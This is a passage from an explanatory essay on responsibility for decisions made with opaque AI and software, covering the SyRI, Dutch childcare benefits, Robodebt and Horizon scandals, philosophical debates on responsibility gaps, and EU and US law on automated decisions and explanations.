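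One such document led to a court case. In June 2026 the US health department changed the rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy and cancelled 53 of 66 grants, as Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant* reported. An expert witness looked for seven articles that the department had cited. Two seemed to be invented, and three were real but had not appeared in the journals named. In August a judge suspended the new rules until the case is decided, but did not restore the cancelled grants. His main reason for the suspension was that the department had not explained why it now wanted only programmes that teach abstinence. He called faulty references like these typical of AI but, as 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva* stresses, he did not find that the department had used it.

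### Two Dutch systems for finding fraud

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication linked records on work, taxes, benefits, housing and other matters to pick out people for officials to investigate for fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

The government had refused to publish the risk model or the indicators, saying that people could adapt their behaviour to them. It told the court that the system did not learn by itself, but the judges said that they could not verify this and that the law would have allowed one that did. The people affected could not check the system either, and the law did not require the government to tell them that the system had flagged them. The government did not appeal.

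SyRI's workings were unverifiable because the government kept them secret. The court did not find that the model was too complicated for people to follow, and if the government's description was accurate, an expert could have read it in an afternoon. The court also did not find that SyRI had been wrong about any particular person.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents over many years of claiming childcare allowance improperly. It interpreted the law so strictly that a family could have to repay a whole year's allowance, often more than €10,000, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

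From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand without being given the reasons for the scores. An official who doesn't know why a file was flagged has to search all of it, and if she assumes that a high score must have a reason, she will treat any irregularity as confirmation.

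"Self-learning" can also describe methods far simpler than neural networks, and the model was only one of the ways families were caught up in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In a well-known case in Eindhoven, a fraud team stopped the allowances of families who used one childminding agency because it suspected the agency of dishonesty. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of these families in 2017, but the tax authority did not change course until 2019. Officials could have checked the claims against invoices and bank statements at any time. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority for its use of nationality. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary committee found that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice".

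### Harm from simple software

In Australia, a simple division caused a scandal of similar size. From 2015 the government compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. Benefits there depend on income in each fortnight, but tax records often give only a yearly total. The system, which became known as Robodebt, divided that total by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight.

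Suppose someone earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and received benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The program would have averaged her A$26,000 for the year to A$1,000 a fortnight, counted that amount as unreported income in every fortnight on benefits, and calculated a debt.

Anyone could have found this error by hand. Before Robodebt, officials asked employers for payslips when the records disagreed. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. From 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government kept using it and did not appeal the rulings.

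The Australian government did not concede in court until November 2019 that a debt calculated by its automated Robodebt scheme was unlawful. By then it had claimed around A$1.7 billion from hundreds of thousands of people. Taxpayers paid for the refunds and the compensation. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and a year later the public service commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken their code of conduct.

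People wrote every line of Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office introduced from 1999. It recorded each branch's sales and cash, and the branch managers, who were mostly self-employed, had to make up any shortfall. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. In 2015, for example, a screen in the Scottish village of Dalmellington failed to close after a transfer of £8,000, and each press of the Enter key recorded the transfer again, until the accounts were wrong by £24,000.

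More than 900 people were convicted of theft, false accounting or similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting software. The Post Office itself brought most of these cases. Fujitsu, which ran the software, kept detailed logs and a list of known errors, and an accountant could have used these records to test many of the shortfalls. Fujitsu's engineers could also change branch accounts remotely, but the Post Office denied this for years. It also told many branch managers that nobody else had reported problems. In 2019 a judge found that the software had contained many errors that could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions.

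A change in the rules of evidence had made the prosecutions easier. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament removed this requirement, and courts fell back on an older presumption that a machine works properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. That presumption is reasonable for a clock or a thermometer, but a branch manager who wanted to challenge it needed logs that her accuser controlled. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether to change the presumption.

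### What prevented people from correcting the errors

Robodebt and Horizon caused grave harm without neural networks, and opacity is not to blame for everything that goes wrong when an organisation uses one. If Detroit's police had used a program with fixed, readable rules for comparing the distances between eyes, nose and mouth, and it had suggested Williams, the detective could have made the same mistake. Even if Horizon had been a neural network, most of the innocent defendants would have had a far better chance of acquittal if the Post Office had given every defendant the logs.

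Secrecy prevented correction in the SyRI and Horizon cases, and a court or legislature can end secrecy by ordering disclosure. In Australia, the burden of proof caused much of the harm, and the government could have gone back to asking employers for payslips without changing the program. In Australia, Britain and the Netherlands, officials or managers were warned that their results were wrong years before they acted on the warnings. An explanation of the software would have done little to help people who had already disregarded an ombudsman or a tribunal.

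It is hard to find a documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a network's opacity itself kept people from correcting an error. In the recent arrests and the invented citations, people found the error as soon as they looked at ordinary evidence. The Dutch officials who had to review unexplained scores came closer to that situation, but the authority might have been able to design the system to give them the main reasons for a score.

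This doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because case reports are a poor way to detect this kind of harm. A case becomes known when somebody can prove that the output was wrong, as Lipps did with her bank records, and such proof is normally enough to correct the error without knowing the network's steps. The woman the bank refused has no such proof. If her forecast of 1.5 is wrong and the only sign of this is the odd weight on her debts, the error can't be corrected because nobody can read the weights, and neither she nor a court would ever learn of it.

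### Why the counts give no error rate

Nobody publishes the total number of searches in the United States, so the sixteen wrongful arrests could have come from a thousand searches or several million. People also rarely investigate the software when a correct match leads to a conviction. The growth in court cases is hard to interpret too. Charlotin's database may be growing because more people use language models, because users check the output less, or because judges have learned to look for errors. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) passed its hundredth British case in October 2026, but that total includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

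Measuring a rate requires examining a whole population, including the items nobody complained about. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) reports that Maxim Topaz and his colleagues at Columbia University did this for 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing. Their program looked up 21.6 million references and classified 1,135 of them, in 619 papers, as invented. The share of papers affected rose from 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in the first three months of 2026.

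This rate may include references invented by people rather than AI. The program checked only references with a digital identifier, and two experts who reviewed 400 of the references it flagged confirmed 86% of them. But the audit found papers that no reader had publicly challenged, and journals had retracted two of the 619 papers by the time of the audit.

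## Who is responsible for a decision based on an AI output

Blame for the wrongful arrests and the invented citations is easy to assign, because a detective or a lawyer could have checked the output against ordinary evidence and did not. Blame is harder to assign when someone relies on an output that she has good reason to trust and cannot quickly check.

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to classify lumps on lung scans as malignant or harmless. The network was right in 95% of earlier cases. A doctor also looks at each scan and makes the final decision. Ruth's lump looks malignant to the doctor, but the network classifies it as harmless, so the doctor follows the network and sends her home. A week later, Henry's lump looks harmless to the doctor, but the network classifies it as malignant. She overrides the network and sends him home. Both lumps turn out to be malignant, and both patients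 get treatment months late.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually start from the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that a person is to blame for an action only if she had control over it and knew what she was doing. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, points out that Aristotle's list of things a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument she uses. In his view, a judge who relies on a computed risk score without knowing how the system arrived at it does not, in a sense, know what she is doing.

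Everyone involved in Ruth's case can appeal to these conditions. The developer can say that training determined the weights, that she cannot tell why the network misread this scan, and that she had no part in Ruth's treatment. The hospital chose the network, but it does not control individual readings and knows only how often they are wrong. The doctor had control because she made the final decision, but she could not tell from the output that Ruth's scan was among the 5% that the network misreads.

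These excuses are weaker than they sound, because people can be to blame without understanding their instruments. A driver doesn't need to understand friction to know that speeding on worn tyres endangers others. Ignorance also excuses people only if nobody could reasonably expect them to find out. If a developer never tested her network on scans from older machines, its unreadable weights don't excuse her, because a test would have shown her the risk.

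### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody can justly take the blame. Traditionally, the user answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. The manual gives the user control by telling her what the machine will do. For a learning machine, nobody can write such a manual. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

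1. It is unjust to blame people for what a machine does unless they had enough control over it.
2. The programmer of a learning machine does not write its rules and cannot check them for errors.
3. What the machine does depends more and more on what it encounters in use, which nobody can foresee.
4. A machine that learns in use has to try things out, so it will inevitably make mistakes.
5. In a growing number of situations nobody can supervise the machine, because it is too fast, has more information than its operator, or would cost too much to watch.
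6. People cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Another is a program that looks for lung cancer cells. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, and Matthias thinks nobody could have asked more of them. He also thinks a good success rate doesn't settle who is responsible, because it doesn't rule out an error in the next case.

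Several of Matthias's premises do not fit the hospital. If the network's weights stay fixed after installation, it doesn't learn in use, so the hospital can test the exact version that will read Ruth's scan. Matthias set aside having an expert check each diagnosis because his program was meant for places without experts, but Ruth had a doctor. His first premise is the most important. In a footnote, he grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. It may be the main one, because people can control whether they sell, buy or follow a machine even if they cannot control each output.

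Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If an engineer on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, people put up with the loss and share the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

### Blame and other kinds of responsibility

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is several problems rather than one. Ruth's case raises at least four questions: whether anyone deserves blame, who owes her reasons for the decision, who has to compensate her, and who has to prevent it from happening again.

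Blame and compensation can be separate. If the hospital's insurance pays for every missed tumour, Ruth gets compensation even if nobody did anything wrong. If the developer was reckless but has gone bankrupt, the developer is to blame but Ruth may get nothing. Organisations sometimes accept one kind of responsibility and refuse another. Danaher (2022) recounts in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that when Facebook's algorithms were found to have helped advertisers place antisemitic ads, the company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had already happened.

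A mistake is harder to prevent from happening again when no one can tell why the network made it. Engineers can add Ruth's scan to the training data, but in the loan network, a training step that corrected one case made the forecasts for others worse. Even without knowing why the network failed, the hospital can count the tumours it misses, stop using it for the kinds of lump it handles badly, or have a second doctor check those cases.

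### Doubts about the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If a person is responsible for a harm, there is no gap. If no person is responsible, and machines are not fit to be blamed, then nobody is to blame, and it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed. On this view, if everyone at the hospital acted reasonably, Ruth has no more reason to look for a culprit than someone struck by lightning.

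This is convincing about blame, but the network differs from lightning because someone bought it and installed it to read scans. Ruth can fairly ask the hospital why it relied on this network and what it will do now, even if she has no one to resent. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the dispute to older disagreements about responsibility, including how much attitudes such as resentment matter. People who think being responsible simply means being a proper target of these attitudes will find it easier to agree with Tigard than people who think it also means owing others an answer.

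The philosopher Peter Königs thinks that even if gaps in responsibility occur, people need not worry too much about them. His view is most attractive when a machine prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose the doctor alone would misjudge 20 lumps in 100, while the network misjudges five. Most patients would probably accept five errors that nobody is to blame for instead of 20 that somebody might be. However, the prospect of blame gives people a reason to be careful. If nobody at the hospital or the developer faces consequences for the five errors, someone still has to make both look for the causes.

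### Responsibility for the decision to rely on a system

Another reply is that people are to blame for relying on an output they have not checked. Coeckelbergh calls such reliance morally problematic at the least, and possibly an attempt to offload responsibility. Danaher discusses Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people who delegate a decision to a machine keep all the responsibility they would have had for making it themselves. Danaher objects that delegating and deciding are separate acts. Two farmers may be right to let an arbitrator divide their land, and they are not to blame if the arbitrator divides it badly.

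Di Nucci's principle would prevent the doctor from using the network as an excuse, but it would not by itself make her blameworthy. It would leave her no worse off than a doctor who misread the scan herself, and doctors are not always to blame for honest misreadings. Her blame also cannot depend on the outcome. She would have followed the network in the same way if it had been right about Ruth, so if following it was careless, it would have been careless then too.

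What matters is how good the decision was, given what she could have known. The 95% record is less helpful here than it seems, because it covers all lumps, and the doctor has a difficult choice only when she and the network disagree. Suppose that half the lumps are malignant, that she and the network are each as accurate on malignant lumps as on harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

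| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 760 | 40 |
| Doctor wrong | 190 | 10 |

The doctor and the network disagree in 230 cases, and the network is right in 190 (83%) of them. Ruth's lump therefore had a 17% chance of being malignant when the doctor sent her home, and Henry's had an 83% chance.

If the doctor could only operate or do nothing, following the network in Ruth's case may have been defensible, but overriding it in Henry's was not. If she could have ordered a biopsy, she should have done so both times, since a one-in-six chance is enough to justify one. To see this, she needed to know how often she and the network had each been right, but not any of the network's steps. If the hospital never gave her those figures, much of the blame belongs to its managers.

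Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, consider the earlier decision to use such a system, mainly through the example of a military commander. They think that, other things being equal, she should not deploy an opaque system, and that she should never deploy one if she has no idea how it might fail. But fatigue and overload can exhaust her judgement. She might, for example, be able to handle the present threats but unable to judge well if the enemy opened a second front. If neither her colleagues nor a more predictable system can help, Wood and Rebera think she may give an opaque system a narrow task, such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles, to save her judgement for other decisions.

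Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns from small signs what an animal is about to do. This seems optimistic, because a handler sees at once when she has misjudged her dog, while a doctor may learn months later, or never, that the network was wrong. The experiments on reviewers also give little reason to think people will sense when an output is wrong. Wood and Rebera add that organisations can redistribute responsibility but never eliminate it. That is a sensible rule for organisations, but it doesn't answer Matthias, who would want to know which of these people had enough control.

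### Meaningful human control

Organisations often try to keep control by having a person approve each output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why this is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present but has no meaningful control. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons and proposed two conditions that they also want to apply to other systems:

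- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and that she may have to answer for it.

At the hospital, one relevant reason is that a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and the relevant facts are about the lump. If the network has learned to recognise the markings of a scanner that the hospital uses for its sickest patients, it could still have a good record, like the program that recognised wolves by the snow. But it would fail the tracking condition, because it would be responding to the scanner instead of the lump.

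The tracing condition is easier to meet because it doesn't require anybody to follow the network's steps. A doctor who knows which lumps the network tends to misread, and has time to act on that knowledge, could meet it. If the network still misread Ruth's scan, it would be clear who has to answer for the decision, but the doctor might not deserve blame.

### Gaps that may be welcome

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when they face tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and every option leaves one unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces such a choice. It is a heavy burden, and others may unfairly blame her whatever she does. Passing the choice to other people moves the burden to them. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, spare its users the sight of disturbing posts but suffer from looking at them. Passing the choice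 to a machine could spare people the burden, since a machine does not suffer, but if people still insist on tracing the choice back to someone, that person will bear it.

The argument does not cover Ruth and Henry, since a lump is either malignant or harmless and the doctor's duties to her two patients did not conflict. It would apply if the hospital could operate on only one of them. Danaher would let a machine make that choice only if people were confident that it was reliable and that it took account of the competing moral considerations. This condition is hard to meet, because the hospital can check the network's readings against biopsies but has no such check for a choice without a right answer. Drawing lots would also spare the doctor the choice, and everyone could follow the steps. Danaher replies that lots are unsuitable when the considerations are unequal or too numerous for people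 to weigh, as when a government divides money among hospitals.

### Many contributors and one culprit

Suppose that the developer trained the network on scans from one make of scanner, the hospital bought another make, a manager cut the time allowed for reading each scan, and the doctor followed the network's output. If any of them had acted differently, Ruth might have got treatment in time, but none of them did anything very bad. In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. This problem differs from Matthias's gap because each person may have had full control over her own contribution.

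In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Coeckelbergh writes that the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person at the wheel, the pedestrian and the state might each be responsible. He notes that calling the responsibility "distributed" does not settle how much each bears, and that some may have an interest in misrepresenting what they did. Records of who did what and when can help investigators even if nobody can interpret the network's weights.

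The person closest to an accident often takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of an operator who had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when part of a reactor core melted. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, and the press blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they got it wrong. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Elish claims that the operators took more of the blame than their limited control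 justified, not that they made no mistakes.

The case of the Uber driver is less clear. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was at least partly at fault.

The doctor could easily become a crumple zone. After Ruth's diagnosis, the doctor's superiors might complain that she should have trusted her own judgment, and after Henry's, that she should have trusted the network. Both complaints would be fair if she had ignored a rule to order a biopsy whenever she or the network suspected cancer. If the hospital had no such rule and allowed her one minute per scan, her superiors would be judging her by facts that only the biopsies revealed.

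### Whether "the system is reliable" is a reason

Coeckelbergh holds that people who use AI owe reasons to the people their decisions affect, and that only people can give such reasons. They can select what the person asking wants and needs to know rather than list every cause.

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) traces the whole worry about opacity to the practice of asking people to justify their decisions. When a bank rejects a woman's credit card application and she asks why, she wants a justification, not just a causal explanation. He calls opacity shallow if the bank could find out the reasons but does not tell her, standard if even the experts do not know them, and deep if they could not possibly find out. Shallow opacity creates no responsibility gap, since someone at the bank could answer and chooses not to. The Dutch government did much the same when it refused to publish SyRI's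 risk model.

Even if nobody knows the network's steps, the doctor can tell Ruth that it classified the lump as harmless and that it is right more often than the doctor herself. According to computational reliabilism, this can justify the doctor's belief that the lump is harmless. Ruth can challenge that belief by asking how often the network is right when the doctor disagrees with it. The answer would be 83% instead of 95%.

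The doctor could explain more to Henry, because she could point to the features of the scan that made his lump look harmless. But given the odds, she made the worse decision. Detailed reasons are therefore a poor guide to whether a decision was sound, and a hospital that judged its doctors by their explanations would encourage them to override the network too often.

Unlike Ruth, the applicant whom the bank refused might accept that the forecast is accurate and still object to the grounds for it. Coeckelbergh gives the example of someone who is refused a loan only because of his neighbourhood. A forecast based on neighbourhoods may be quite accurate, so the bank cannot answer this objection by showing that its forecasts have been right. It would have to test whether otherwise similar applicants from different neighbourhoods get different forecasts, because a network can infer a neighbourhood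 from other facts.

Müller notes that people demand more justification when the stakes are high, as in court. If a judge keeps a defendant in prison longer because of a risk score, the score's accuracy gives her a reason to expect another offence. She still has to explain why the risk of a future offence should lengthen his punishment for a past one.

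## What the law demands of those who decide with AI

Philosophers disagree about what the bank owes the applicant it refused, but she can only force it to provide what the law requires. EU law does not require the bank to retrace its network's calculations for her, and the EU's highest court has held that a description of every step would not count as an explanation.

### When a score is already a decision

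The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the people affected have explicitly consented. Those people can then normally ask for a human to intervene, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people find out which data an organisation holds about them and, for such automated decisions, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

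The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes it harder for a bank to avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee sign every refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA described its method to her in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

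The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the score to OQ, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally would not know how the score came about. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

This result depends on a finding of fact, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The German court had reported that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice did not say how often a bank would have to depart from the scores before they no longer counted as decisions. An applicant can hardly find this out, because only the bank has the figures. The case also involved two companies, whereas the bank in the loan example calculates its own forecasts. EU data protection authorities have long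 held that a token signature does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

### What an explanation has to contain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the score it disclosed indicated very good credit standing.

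A Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the firm still had to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have had to supply scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. An organisation cannot satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also cannot refuse to explain because the calculation is too complex. The Court suggested that telling the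 person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but left that for the Austrian court to judge.

The Court wants the person affected by a decision to understand it well enough to challenge it. A complete printout of the 98 billion operations behind one token would not help her do this, even if she confirmed that the arithmetic was correct.

The word "actually" is difficult to apply to neural networks, because somebody would have to know which principles the system applied. Even with full access to their own model, Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Court's suggestion gives a bank a practical way to comply, since the bank can rerun its network with other data without understanding how the network works inside.

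The expert's list would have let the woman verify the explanation herself, but under the Court's ruling she may have to depend on others to do so. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company therefore can't withhold its model from everyone, as the Dutch government tried to do with SyRI. But somebody at the authority or the court must be able to judge what the company submits.

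Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments had passed.

### Logs, oversight and explanations under the AI Act

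The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by purpose, including hiring, law enforcement and assessing people's creditworthiness. A model that counts as AI gets no exemption for being readable. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a bank that builds a network for its own loans is both.

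Four articles matter most to someone who cannot check a network's steps:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically while it is in use, so that people can monitor it and identify risks.
- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and to remain aware of automation bias.
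- Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must normally keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when a system on the Annex III list helps to make decisions about them.
- Article 86 gives a person a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer. They must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, if it significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

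None of these articles requires anyone to follow a network's calculations. The logs record how a system is used, and for most systems the Act does not specify exactly what they must contain. It is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must record each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. At least two competent people must also confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this for the police if they consider it disproportionate. The rule might have helped Robert Williams in Detroit, although two people comparing photographs of lookalikes can both be wrong.

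Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so it also covers decisions in which an employee played a real part. However, the "main elements" of a decision may be less than the "procedure and principles" that the Court of Justice requires under the GDPR. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Credit assessment falls under the earlier date, as National Law Review reports, and medical devices under the later one.

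According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, these duties generally apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore install a network in November 2027 and use the same design for years without coming under them. It is unclear when retraining would count as such a change. In the loan example, one training step reversed a decision without changing the design.

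It is also doubtful whether Article 86 was delayed with the other duties. The Commission's proposal delayed only the sections that classify high-risk systems and set out duties for providers and deployers, while Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies. On that wording, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk does not yet apply. A bank could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027. Until a court settles this, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

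### Injury and the burden of proof

The most important change for compensating physical injury is the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A manufacturer that was not careless is still liable if its product is defective.

Ruth, whose tumour the hospital's network classified as harmless, would normally have to prove that the network was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose what it knows. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the network was defective.

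Under a further rule that deals with opacity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if Ruth shows that what she cannot prove is at least likely, and if proving it would be excessively difficult for her despite any disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and adds that a claimant need not explain an AI system's particular characteristics to establish this difficulty. The developer can still rebut the presumption.

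This helps Ruth less than it seems to. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A network that misreads 5% of lumps may meet that standard, so one wrong answer is weak evidence of a defect. Her case would be stronger if she could show that the network often fails on scans from the hospital's make of scanner, and she might find evidence of this in the developer's test records. She would also have to show at least that earlier treatment would probably have spared her some harm.

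The developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor who followed the network, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. That makes it harder to use the doctor as a moral crumple zone. The developer may be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science at the time. Countries can restrict this defence, and it would be weak if an ordinary test on another scanner would have revealed the defect.

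The new rules apply only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so a network sold before then is still covered by the old ones. A directive also gives Ruth no direct claim against a private company. If her country misses the deadline, its courts can only interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

The woman who was refused a loan can't use the directive. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. According to the preamble, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some claims of this kind easier to prove, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

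### One refused loan under the EU rules

Suppose the applicant lives in the EU and the bank refuses her in December 2026. She earns 1,000 a month and owes 2,000. The network forecasts a loss of 1,500, which is above the bank's limit of 1,200.

She can start by asking for her data under Article 15, normally free of charge, and the bank usually has a month to reply. If the file contains somebody else's debts, she can have it corrected. If the network decided alone, she is also entitled to the kind of explanation the Austrian customer won. If the bank's staff almost always follow the network, she can argue that it in effect made the decision alone.

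She has another route that does not depend on the word "solely". An EU directive on consumer credit, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, lets a borrower ask for human intervention whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing of her data. The lender then has to give her a clear explanation, hear her view and review its decision if she asks. If it refuses her, it must also tell her promptly and, where the assessment was automated, say so.

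The bank now reruns the network with different figures. It could tell her that she would have got the loan with debts of 400 or less, which is true and sounds sensible. She should ask about her income too. If she still owed 2,000 but earned only 800, the network would forecast 1.5 · 800 = 1,200, and the bank would lend to her. So an honest answer is that she earns too much. No lender believes that a higher income makes someone a worse risk, so she can challenge the refusal on this ground without seeing the weights.

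She found the fault only because somebody varied the right input. A network with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs that a bank could vary together, changing each input by any amount. The Court of Justice did not say who chooses the variations. A bank could report only those that make its network look reasonable, so a reviewer or a data protection authority should be free to try others.

The bank can answer her only if it kept her data, the limit and the weights it used that day. If it has since run the training step and saved only the new weights, it will get a forecast of 1,000 and find no reason for the refusal. From December 2027, it will also have to keep logs, put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses such a system, unless the network falls under the exception for older systems.

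The burden of proof depends on the claim. As the Court of Justice noted in the SCHUFA case, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's principles. To get compensation, however, a rejected loan applicant must prove a breach, harm and a link between them. The link is hard to establish, because the bank might have refused her even if it had followed the law. If she suspects discrimination by sex or ethnic origin, she must present facts that suggest it, and the bank must then prove that it did not discriminate. None of these rules gives her a right to the loan or clearly requires the bank to prove that its forecast was right.

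### Other approaches

In the United States, the same rules apply to a refusal of credit whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

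This right is broader than the one in Article 22 but less informative. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The bank could write "income", and the applicant would naturally assume that she earns too little. The commentary also allows more than one method for picking out the main factors, and different methods can disagree, as they did in giving her debts scores of 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

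In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a circular that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, including 67 documents in a single notice in May 2025. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the circular only interpreted, so it remains whatever the bureau does with its guidance on algorithms.

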